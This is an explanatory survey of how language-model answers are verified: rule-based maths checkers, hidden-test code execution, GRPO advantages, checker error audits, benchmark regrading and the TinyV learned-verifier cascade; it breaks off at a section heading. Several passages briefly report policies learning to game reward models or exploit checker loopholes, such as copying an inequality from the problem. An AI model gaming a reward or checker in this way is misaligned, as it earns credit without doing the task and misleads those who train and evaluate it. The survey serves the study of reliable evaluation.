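# Exact answer checking and hidden-test execution as verifiers for language models: cost, errors and learned substitutes

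## How answers and programs are given a verdict

A verifier is a procedure that takes a problem and a response and returns a verdict or score on whether the response is correct. Developers use verifiers to grade and train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Verifiers work well for mathematics and programming because many exercises in both end in a number or a program, which a computer can check without following the reasoning.

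Most verdicts come from exact answer checking or hidden tests. Exact answer checking extracts the final answer from a response and applies a rule to test whether it equals the reference answer, which is known to be correct. Hidden tests check whether code is correct by running it on inputs the model did not see while writing it. Where these checks are unavailable or cost too much, developers use trained models. A reward model scores a response without running it or comparing it with a reference answer. A model judge is a language model that reads the response, usually alongside the reference answer, and judges whether the response is correct.

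### From response to verdict

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The question is how many cookies each person eats. A model works this out in a few lines (eight dozen is 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6) and writes 6 in the box that the prompt requires for the final answer. The checker finds the box, copies its contents, strips any spaces or units and compares the result with the stored reference answer. Both are 6, so the verdict is "correct", or 1.

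An 8 in the box would get 0, as would a 6 outside the box if the checker looks only inside it. A character-by-character comparison would also reject a boxed 12/2, even though it equals 6, so some checkers parse both answers as mathematical expressions and use an algebra library such as SymPy to test whether they are equal. The checker never examines the lines about the dozens.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI's report on its model of that name, includes an example of a programming task. The input is a word and a whole number k. A stretch of the word is complete if every letter in it occurs exactly k times and neighbouring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet. The program must print the number of complete stretches. For the word "igigee" and k = 2, the answer is 3, counting "igig", "ee" and the whole word. The problem statement includes this example and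 a guarantee that the words total at most 100,000 letters.

Suppose the model responds with a program that goes through every stretch and counts its letters. The verifier copies the program into a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, runs it on each hidden input in turn, and compares the printed output with the expected one. The program handles short words in time, but a word of 100,000 letters has about five billion stretches, so the program exceeds its time limit and the verdict is 0. A program that passes only some of the tests often gets no reward. In *Ring-lite* (2025), the report on a reasoning model of that name, a program gets a reward of 1 only if it passes every test.

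The cookie problem has one correct answer, which is stored in the checker. A program, however, has to be right on every permitted input, and the tests try only some of them, so it can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

### What developers do with a verdict

The simplest use of verdicts is to score a benchmark by running the model on a fixed set of problems and reporting the share of responses that the verifier accepts. A verdict can also serve as the reward in training, where it steers the policy (the model being trained) towards responses that pass. Developers also use verdicts to filter training data. *DeepSeek-R1* describes building example solutions by sampling several attempts at each of thousands of problems from an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and keeping only the readable ones with a correct final answer. After training, developers can use verdicts to choose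 among several responses. Best-of-N selection generates N responses to one question and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest.

The accuracy gained by selecting among several responses depends on the verifier. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, had a one-billion-parameter model answer each of 512 GSM8K questions 32 times. A single response was correct 20.9% of the time. Taking the most common answer among the 32, which needs no verifier, raised accuracy to 45.5%. A perfect verifier reached 77.2%, the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once.

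Hou could build that perfect selector only because GSM8K comes with reference answers. Developers choose the problems for scoring, rewarding and filtering in advance, so they can pick ones that have a reference answer or a set of tests. Someone who asks a model a new question normally has neither, and if the answer were already stored, the system could return it without using the model. Programmers sometimes have tests, for instance when they want a change to a project that already has a test suite, but those tests were written before the change.

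### From learned verifiers to RLVR

Cobbe and colleagues built their verifier for this gap. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label from the problem and the solution. The learned verifier therefore still depended on exact answer checking for all its training labels. On a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest predicted chance of being right. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Beyond 400 solutions per problem, accuracy began to fall, which the team attributed to a growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

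Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely, also relied on learned scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and took its rewards from a reward model. Later that year, *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open model of the same name, replaced the reward model with a verification function and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It describes a run on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. A correct response received 10 points and an incorrect one received none. On GSM8K, a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while one with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%. *Tulu 3* acknowledges that others had already trained on answer matching for mathematics alone.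 The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) nonetheless treats this small run as a precursor of the reasoning models that followed.

DeepSeek-AI combined GRPO with rule-based rewards at a much larger scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training with rewards for correct answers and the required format. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because policies learned to game them during large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computation. The company used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no rule could check. It limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage because it found that longer exposure could also lead to gaming.

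### How a verdict changes the model

One complete attempt by the policy at a task is a rollout. In GRPO the policy makes a group of rollouts at the same problem, often 8 or 16, and the verifier gives each a reward *r*, usually 1 or 0. The training program then computes an advantage for each rollout:

*advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

If three of eight responses pass, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8, or 0.484. Each passing response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. Apart from rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets that response's advantage, and training shifts the model's parameters to make the passing responses more likely and the failing ones less likely. A passing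 response gets a larger advantage when fewer of the others pass. If only one of the eight had passed, it would have received +2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

Implementations differ in small ways. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses rewards of 1 and −1, which give the same advantages because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight inside the square root, and adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The advantages for the group above are then +1.21 and −0.72.

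If all eight responses pass, the mean reward is 1 and every reward equals it, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which leaves 0/0, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The advantage is also zero if all eight fail. In both cases, the rewards provide no training signal, even though the policy has written eight responses and the verifier has checked them all.

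Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for rewards of 1 and 0, the GRPO update on one problem exactly equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between two directions. The first is the average direction that makes the passing responses more likely, and the second, which is subtracted from it, is the average direction that makes the failing ones more likely. The standard deviation is 0.5 when four of eight responses pass, 0.33 when one does, and 0 when all pass or all fail.

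Unanimous groups, in which every rollout is correct or every rollout is wrong, are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts is unanimous with probability *pᴳ* + (1 − *p*)*ᴳ*. For eight rollouts, that is under 1% at *p* = 0.5 and 66% at *p* = 0.05. In an extreme case reported by Hou, the small model solved 0.08% of GSM8K questions without worked examples in the prompt, so about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a run would have provided a training signal. Three worked examples raised the solve rate to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups provide a signal. Bay and Yearick put the unanimous share at 44% for groups of eight on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates.

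*DAPO* addresses this by discarding groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect and sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step to a system that already had several other improvements raised its AIME score from 42 to 50. The discarded rollouts still take compute to generate and check, but *DAPO* argues that training need not slow down, because the longest responses determine how long generation takes.

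### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. They accept wrong responses (false positives) and reject correct ones (false negatives). The table shows invented counts for 1,000 responses to mathematics problems.

| | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 516 | 4 (false positives) | 520 |
| Verifier rejects | 84 (false negatives) | 396 | 480 |
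| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 516 of 520, or 99.2%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, here 516 of 600, or 86%. These illustrative counts are based on the rule-based checkers that Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which had precision above 99% and average recall of 86%. A benchmark that used this verifier would report a score of 52% for a model whose true accuracy is 60%.

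The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts (4 of 400, or 1%), and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects (84 of 600, or 14%). Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, changes with the difficulty of the problems even when the checker stays the same. On a harder set with 100 correct responses and 900 wrong ones, a checker with the same two rates accepts 86 correct responses and 9 wrong ones, so precision drops from 99% to 91%.

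All of these figures depend on how "correct" is defined. A response can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues counted such responses as false positives among their training labels. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) leave this choice to the designer. Such a response is a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, and a success if only the final answer matters. Most reported error rates for mathematics checkers concern the final answer.

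### Four costs behind the word "expensive"

People who call verification expensive may mean that the reference answer or tests are hard to obtain, that each verdict takes a lot of computation, that verdicts are slow to arrive, or that the checker is hard to maintain. A system can have some of these problems without the others.

Reference answers come from people, who sometimes make mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues had human writers compose GSM8K and estimated, from how often workers agreed on answers, that fewer than 2% of the problems contain breaking errors. One of the three sample problems in their paper contains such an error. Tina buys 36 cans of soda for a party of six, where three people drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five. They drink 22 cans, which leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the cans drunk and gets 11, so a checker using this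 reference answer rejects every correct response. Correct reference answers may also need to be converted into a form that a rule can check. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite questions so that their answers became whole numbers. For example, a question whose answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c* would ask for *a* + *b* + *c* instead. DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of its training set because their correctness is hard to determine.

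DeepSeek-AI collected 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, whose original tests are not public, so it created its own. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a language model wrote programs that generate test inputs. The developers then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and from the rest they selected tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. The method therefore needs some solutions already known to be correct and others known to be incorrect.

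Once the reference answer exists, a rule-based mathematics check takes little computation because it only parses and compares two short expressions. For a rough sense of scale, a training step on open-ended writing in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) took 121.6 seconds with random rewards. Comparing each response with a reference text by counting shared word sequences added 0.7% to that time, and querying a reward model added 8.3%. Running programs takes more computation. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) tested 42,496 programs at an estimated 20 to 30 seconds of processor time each, or 250 to 400 processor-hours in total. A reward model scored the same number of programs in two to three hours on a single graphics chip, though an hour on such a chip costs more than an hour on an ordinary processor.

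A slow check need not delay training, because the system can do other work while the check runs. DeepSeek-AI hid the delay from its slow rule-based checks by overlapping them with generation, but it still attributed its limited use of reinforcement learning on software engineering to long evaluation times. Later measurements suggest that the model takes longer to generate its work than the verifier takes to check it. In *Dockerless* (2026), coding agents took 2,308 seconds on average to complete a rollout, and the reward took another 41 to 180 seconds depending on the verifier. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports training steps of about an hour in which proof-checking tools ran alongside generation, and shortening the time limit on those tools did not shorten a step. The checks still require the same computation when they overlap with generation.

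Reward models and rule-based checkers need different kinds of maintenance. A reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes, so the *DeepSeekMath* team repeatedly retrained theirs on new samples mixed with 10% of older data. A rule-based checker needs no retraining, but people have to write its rules and extend them whenever a correct answer takes a form the rules don't cover. Huang and colleagues describe this work as slow and dependent on knowledge of the subject. Their examples of correct answers that the rules miss include 0.5π for an angle of 90° and "180 minutes" where the reference answer is "3 hours".

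## Checking mathematical answers by rule

Math-Verify is an open-source Python library from Hugging Face that researchers use to score benchmarks and compute rewards. They often instead use the checker that Alibaba's Qwen team wrote to evaluate its mathematics models, or a simpler one that comes with the training framework VERL. The three differ mainly in how many ways of writing the same answer their rules cover.

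### From text to verdict

A checker first has to find the final answer. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* searches the response for text patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the library starts with the last match and keeps the first one it can convert into a mathematical expression. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a simplified version of the Qwen checker, has a shorter list. It looks for a boxed answer, then for the words "the answer is". If it finds neither, it takes the last number in the response, so a response ending "so 3 of the 8 remain" is read as answering 8 instead of 3.

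A checker that extracts answers too loosely can accept wrong responses. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built a deliberately faulty checker that takes the first number in a response as the answer. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses written to expose such faults. Requiring a marked final answer cut the number to 28, and tightening the numerical comparison as well cut it to zero. Ray also ran Math-Verify on 100 responses, 60 of them wrong under a strict answer format. It accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the wrong ones. Those 10 gave the right value in running text but not as a marked final answer, so accepting them is an error only if the task requires one.

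The next step is cleaning. Models usually write formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, where one half is `\frac{1}{2}` and the same fraction in larger type is `\dfrac{1}{2}`. Checkers convert one form into the other and delete spaces, currency signs and units. ModelScope's list of units, drawn mainly from a set of word problems, includes "monkey", "soldier" and "apple" as well as the metre and the kilogram, so "12 apples" becomes 12. Math-Verify also turns "x = 1" into 1 and 10% into 0.1, and it can repair malformed LaTeX. Hugging Face recommends switching that repair off when the verdict serves as a reward, so that a model gets no reward for an invalid formula.

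A parser then converts the cleaned text into an object that SymPy, the algebra library, can manipulate. Math-Verify first checks whether the two cleaned strings are identical, since this test needs the least computation. If they differ, it checks whether the expressions have the same structure apart from order, so *a* + *b* matches *b* + *a*. For numeric expressions, it checks whether the values agree to a set precision. It can also subtract one expression from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero, which can establish that (*x* + 1)² equals *x*² + 2*x* + 1. For matrices and finite sets, it compares the elements one by one.

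Simplifying an awkward expression can take a very long time, as the documentation of *symeval*, another checker, notes. Most checkers therefore set a time limit. *MathRubric*, which wraps Math-Verify for use in training, allows five seconds by default. A script hosted on Hugging Face, adapted from the Qwen checker, allows one second and returns "wrong" if the comparison has not finished. cobi-inc's *math grader* tries to avoid the problem by not using SymPy on expressions that look likely to hang it.

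### Worked examples

If the reference answer is 0.5 and the response has 1/2 in its box, the strings differ, but the Qwen-derived script evaluates 1/2 as 0.5 and accepts it. A checker that only compares strings would reject 12/36 when the reference is 1/3, while SymPy reduces 12/36 to 1/3 and finds no difference. A checker can also be strict on purpose. If the reference is a whole number, cobi-inc's checker accepts only a whole number, so it rejects 6/2 when the reference is 3, which makes sense when an exercise asks for a simplified result.

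When a problem's answer is an interval, a checker can accept a wrong response or reject a correct one. The Qwen-derived script splits an interval at the comma and compares the endpoints but not the brackets, so it accepts [1, 2] when the reference is (1, 2), even though only the first includes 1 and 2. Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < *x* < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face chose this asymmetry because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn the reward by copying the inequality from the problem.

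Deleting units helps when the reference is 10 and the response has "10 cm". It doesn't help when equal answers use different units, because "180 minutes" and "3 hours" become 180 and 3, and 45° and π/4 become 45 and π/4. It can also create false positives. If the unit is in a LaTeX text command, the Qwen-derived script reduces both "3 hours" and "3 minutes" to 3 and treats them as equal.

Other rules in the same script prevent some correct answers from being rejected but allow some wrong ones to pass. To allow for percentages, the script accepts a number 100 times larger or smaller than the reference, so 50 passes for 0.5, but 500 also passes for 5. Both 500 and 5 are possible answers in the AIME competition, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The script also rounds numbers below 1 to two significant figures before comparing them, so 0.334 passes for 0.333. This includes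 negative numbers, so −149 passes for −150. Such false matches must be rare in ordinary responses, since the precision of rule-based checkers on mathematics is close to 100%.

### An audit of four checkers

Measuring a checker's errors usually requires someone to decide which responses are correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`. If the checker rejects a rewritten answer, that is certainly a false negative. Xin also made changes that alter the value, and accepting any of those altered answers is certainly a false positive.

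The audit started from 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,990 came from GSM8K, the competition collection MATH and a larger collection called Big-Math. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers. The audit applied 43 kinds of change to the answers and ran four checkers on the results, producing 307,420 verdicts. Two of the checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, one that extracts LaTeX and one that extracts plain expressions such as 1/2. The third, a string normaliser derived from the DeepSeekMath code, cleans both answers and compares the text. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison, then SymPy.

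Some checkers do not claim to read every format. Xin listed what each one is supposed to handle and counted errors only there.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites | Accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 0% |

The second column shows that the checkers were not all scored on the same inputs, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The string normaliser's total leaves out sets and unreduced fractions such as 12/36, all of which it rejected. Adding back the formats that Xin set aside lowers the normaliser's rate to about 87% of all 31,266 rewrites, level with the cascade, and the plain-expression configuration's rate to about 42%. Excluding the generated answers gives rates of 87.8%, 88.3%, 84.1% and 57.5%, in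 the order of the table. Both adjustments change the ranking at the top but leave a large gap between checkers.

The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, but Hugging Face intends them for different inputs, plain extraction for simple numbers and LaTeX extraction for formulas. Its documentation recommends using both together on model responses. It describes this combination as the default, whereas Xin calls LaTeX extraction the default. If the audit ran LaTeX extraction alone, it did not test the recommended set-up. Xin used version 0.9.0, dated 10 January 2026 in PyPI's *recent updates for math-verify*.

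Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain configuration's. Both accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. These shares are high partly because such changes made up half of the tests, but the LaTeX configuration also rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and only about 3% of all the others. An earlier report had attributed one evaluation program's failure to match roughly 6% of reference answers with themselves to LaTeX parsing. Parsing LaTeX is hard, but removing a trailing full stop takes one line of code, which ModelScope's version already includes.

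The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets, but there were only 634 of them, so this weakness has little effect on the 3% figure. It would matter more than the problem with full stops on a collection of problems whose answers are mostly sets. Xin's rates describe rewrites, and models do not produce each kind of rewrite equally often.

### Tolerance and large numbers

The cascade accepts two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.0001 of their size, a relative tolerance that the Qwen-derived checkers also use. A tolerance is necessary because a response may give 0.33333 for 1/3. The permitted difference grows with the reference answer. It is 0.1 for a reference of 1,000, so the checker rejects 1,001. It is 1 for 10,000, so 10,001 passes, and 100 for a million, so 1,000,100 passes.

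Xin tested this by changing 1,287 whole-number answers by one. The cascade accepted every wrong answer whose reference was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest. The other three checkers rejected every wrong answer. The cascade's false positive rate was 16.0% because 206 of the 1,287 references were 10,000 or more. The rate would be zero on a benchmark whose answers are all below 10,000, and it could be 100% on one about populations or large factorials. A checker can avoid this fault by requiring exact equality whenever both answers are whole numbers.

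### Rejection and failure to return a verdict

A checker rejects an answer when it has parsed it, compared it with the reference and found the two unequal. If the checker crashes or runs out of time, it has made no comparison. The cascade accepted every equivalent rewrite for which it returned a verdict, and all its failures were parsing errors. It returned no verdict for any of the 2,062 unreduced fractions or the 634 sets. Math-Verify always returned a verdict, and all its failures were rejections.

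A crash and a rejection often have the same effect on a model in training, because a program such as the Qwen-derived script turns a timeout into "wrong" and the reward is zero. But the developer has to repair them differently, since a crash suggests a problem in the parser or the software installed with it, and a rejection suggests one in the rules for cleaning and comparing. Counting crashes as rejections also distorts error rates. A checker that crashed on every wrong answer would have a false positive rate of zero, even though it had rejected none of them. Xin therefore reports separately how often each checker returned a verdict. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, a wrapper around Math-Verify, returns an "error" status if it cannot parse either answer. A training system could then drop the response or pass it to a model judge.

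### Recall on real responses

Models rarely end a boxed answer with a line break, so a checker's recall on real responses can be much higher than its score in Xin's audit. Huang and colleagues measured recall on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The first four datasets in the table contain mathematics problems, and WebInstruct-Verified covers a broader range of subjects, including physics and finance.

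| Collection | VERL | Qwen | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Huang and colleagues stress an average recall of 86%, which is the figure for the VERL checker, a tool that mainly compares strings. The other two checkers average 92% and 93% recall on the mathematics collections. All three checkers had precision of at least 98% on every collection, including WebInstruct-Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled which responses were correct, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 responses.

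Recall falls as the answers become more varied. One reference answer in the study is *C*ₙ⁴, the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. The model wrote the same quantity as *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24, and the checker rejected it. Huang and colleagues also found lower recall for stronger models, which they attribute to harder problems that only those models solve and whose answers the rules handle badly. A checker may therefore reject a larger share of correct responses as models improve.

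Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. This figure is the share of rejections that are mistaken, which is easily confused with the false negative rate. The share depends on how good the model is. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of correct responses and all wrong ones. About 5% of its rejections are mistaken if the model solves half the problems, and nearly 50% are mistaken if the model solves 95% of them.

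### Answers that are not numbers

Math-Verify did far worse in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), which studies answers that are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. On the paper's test set for checkers, Principia VerifyBench, Math-Verify agreed with the correct labels in only 5.95% of cases. The way the cases were selected explains much of this. The team took 200 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's model o3, acting as a judge, gave opposite verdicts, 100 in each direction. Human annotators settled 168 of them, finding o3 right in 158 and Math-Verify right in 10. The 5.95% is therefore how often Math-Verify was right when it disagreed with o3. It doesn't measure how often the two disagree, or Math-Verify's error rate on an ordinary set of problems.

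For the disputed answers, the published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify wrongly accepted 88 and wrongly rejected 70. The two counts are close because disputes were sampled equally in both directions, but the 88 confirmed false positives show that the near-perfect precision on short answers may not carry over to complicated ones.

Aggarwal and colleagues give examples of the false negatives. In one, the reference and the response give the same generating function as an infinite product, but the reference uses *n* as the index and the response uses *m*. The reference also begins with the words "The generating function is". In another, the only differences are the order of two symbols and whether the *i* for the imaginary unit is upright or italic. A third pair gives the same probability density with its terms in a different order. A mathematician would see at once that each pair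 matches, but a rule-based checker needs separate rules to treat *n* and *m* as interchangeable labels, ignore the opening words and read both kinds of *i* as the same number. Numerical answers need few such rules, which is one reason benchmark designers prefer them.

### Consequences for benchmark scores

In practice, the share of a model's correct answers that a checker rejects depends on how the model formats them, so these errors can change how models rank. Suppose model A solves 96% of the problems and model B solves 92%, and the checker rejects 5% of A's correct answers and none of B's. A then scores 91.2% and ranks below B. If the checker rejected the same share of every model's correct answers, scores would be too low but the ranking would not change.

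The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's former public ranking of open models, rejected correct answers on a large scale because of their format. Its checker required responses to end with a set sentence beginning "Final answer is". *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM* (invalid-access, 2024), a user's post from July 2024, pointed out that Meta's large model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored only 2.72 on the hardest MATH problems. When another user, ChuckMcSneed, questioned a similar result in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the leaderboard's staff confirmed that a correct answer counted only if it followed the format.

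Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports the results of regrading all 3,751 submitted models. On average, each model was credited with solving 61 more of the 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled. The DeepSeek models had put their answers in boxes, which the old checker could not read. The top 20 for mathematics changed completely, and some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

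Current checkers differ less, but the differences can still exceed the gap between two competing models. Hugging Face's documentation lists MATH scores of 8.0% with an older evaluation program, 12.9% with the Qwen checker and 13.3% with Math-Verify. It presents the highest score as a sign of the best checker. A checker that accepted wrong answers would also raise scores, so the scores alone don't establish this, but the high precision that Huang and colleagues measured supports it for short answers. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only the method of extracting the answer can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

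Xin recommends that authors publish the checker's name, version and extraction settings, along with the version of the parsing software, which can also change verdicts. Few papers report these details. Without them, a difference of two or three points between scores from different papers is weak evidence that one model is better at mathematics.

### Wrong reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, as in the soda problem from GSM8K, even a perfect comparison rejects correct responses and accepts any that repeat the mistake. If 2% of a benchmark's references are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%, and for a model that scores 97%, most of the missing points may be due to wrong references.

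A checker can also extract the wrong value from a correct reference. ModelScope's program runs the reference through the same extraction steps as the response. If a dataset stores the reference as 1/2 without a box, the program finds neither a box nor the phrase "the answer is", so it takes the last number, 2, as the reference and then rejects an answer of 1/2 and accepts 2.

Some reference answers are merely incomplete, for instance because they give only one of two valid solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a model's answers that had been marked wrong. It found that 16.4% were correct and had been rejected because the reference was incomplete or the comparison failed. Expensive research benchmarks also contain errors. According to the blog abvx, correcting FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, raised models' scores considerably, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly helped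 find many of the errors.

Good references take skilled people's time. For their benchmark of graduate-level problems, Aggarwal and colleagues first used a model to discard questions that were incomplete, had several parts or did not call for a mathematical object as the answer. They then inspected the remaining problems by hand, which left 2,286. During evaluation they dropped another 128 because the judge's verdicts on them varied too much. For Principia VerifyBench, eight annotators judged 200 pairs of answers, with two judgements for each pair. They only had to decide whether two expressions were equivalent, without solving the problem, but the team still discarded 32 pairs because the annotators did not agree.

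That amount of work is infeasible for training sets with hundreds of thousands of problems, so Aggarwal and colleagues used a model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write both the problems and the reference answers. The model answered each problem eight times, and the team kept an answer as the reference if at least five of the eight attempts were equivalent. The answers were too complicated to compare by rule, so the same model also judged whether they were equivalent. It was sometimes inconsistent, matching one answer with a second and the second with a third, but not the first with the third. The team corrected for this and removed unsuitable problems, which reduced 382,920 candidates to 248,748. No person had to solve any of them, but agreement between attempts is weaker evidence than a checked solution, because if the model makes the same mistake in five of its eight attempts, that mistake becomes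 the reference answer.

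## Adding a learned model to a maths answer checker

To recover correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects, a developer can have a language model recheck the rejected answers. Alternatively, a reward model can score every response, and the scores can be used to rank responses that received the same verdict from the rules. Both methods are risky because the policy can learn to exploit the learned model's mistakes.

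### A second opinion on rejected answers

The audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times and graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker. Two other language models then re-examined every boxed answer that the checker had rejected. They counted a rejection as mistaken only if both models marked the answer correct, which happened 87,000 times. They reviewed 200 of these cases by hand and found one error. Mistaken rejections made up less than 9% of the total of about a million responses, not the figure of over 38% given in the paper's abstract.

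Most of the mistakes involved words in the reference or the response. For example, the checker rejected a response with only "stopped" in its box when the reference was "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often". Differences in formatting were the second most common source of mistakes, and differences in notation were the third.

TinyV is a model with 1.5 billion parameters, used to detect such cases. It runs in a cascade with Prime Verifier, which checks the boxed answer first. If Prime Verifier accepts the answer, the reward is 1 and TinyV does not run. If Prime Verifier rejects it, TinyV takes the problem, the reference answer and the boxed answer as input and outputs "True" or "False", which determines the reward.

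This design can only add acceptances. As an invented example, suppose the rules reject 14% of correct responses and accept 1% of wrong ones, and the model rejects 20% of the correct responses that reach it and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The cascade's false negative rate is then 0.14 × 0.20, or 2.8%, down from 14%. Its false positive rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%, up from 1%. The real numbers for TinyV are unknown because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, its false positive rate is unreported.

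TinyV's training data came partly from the audit, labelled with the larger models' verdicts. To add variety, the team had a 72-billion-parameter model write more answers that were equivalent to a reference but likely to fail the rules, and language models labelled these too. The team drew 159,000 of the resulting 638,000 examples, half labelled "True" and half "False", and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. They also trained a version that writes an analysis before its verdict. It helped the policy about as much as the one-word version, but a training run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. The one-word version adds 6% to the time of a training step.

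Xu and colleagues then trained two policies with GRPO on 5,000 problems whose answers had caused false negatives.

| Policy | Reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules, then TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
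| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules, then TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, and most of each comes from HardVerify-Math. The team built this benchmark from 250 problems on which Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer, and graded it with a language model. Over the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. These smaller gains may understate what the policies learned, because Prime Verifier graded those benchmarks and gave no credit for answers that only TinyV would recognise.

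The gain plausibly comes from having fewer unanimous groups, which give GRPO no signal. Early in a run with rules alone, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for half of the problems, while the larger models found none for only 35%. In the 15% of problems that make up the difference, the policy had found a correct solution at least once but learned nothing from it. Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that false negatives make each training step smaller. The proof compares a policy trained on correct rewards with one trained on faulty rewards, and it treats the gap between their success rates as constant from one step to the next. Its assumptions do not guarantee this, so the training runs are better evidence.

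### More accurate verdicts, small gains

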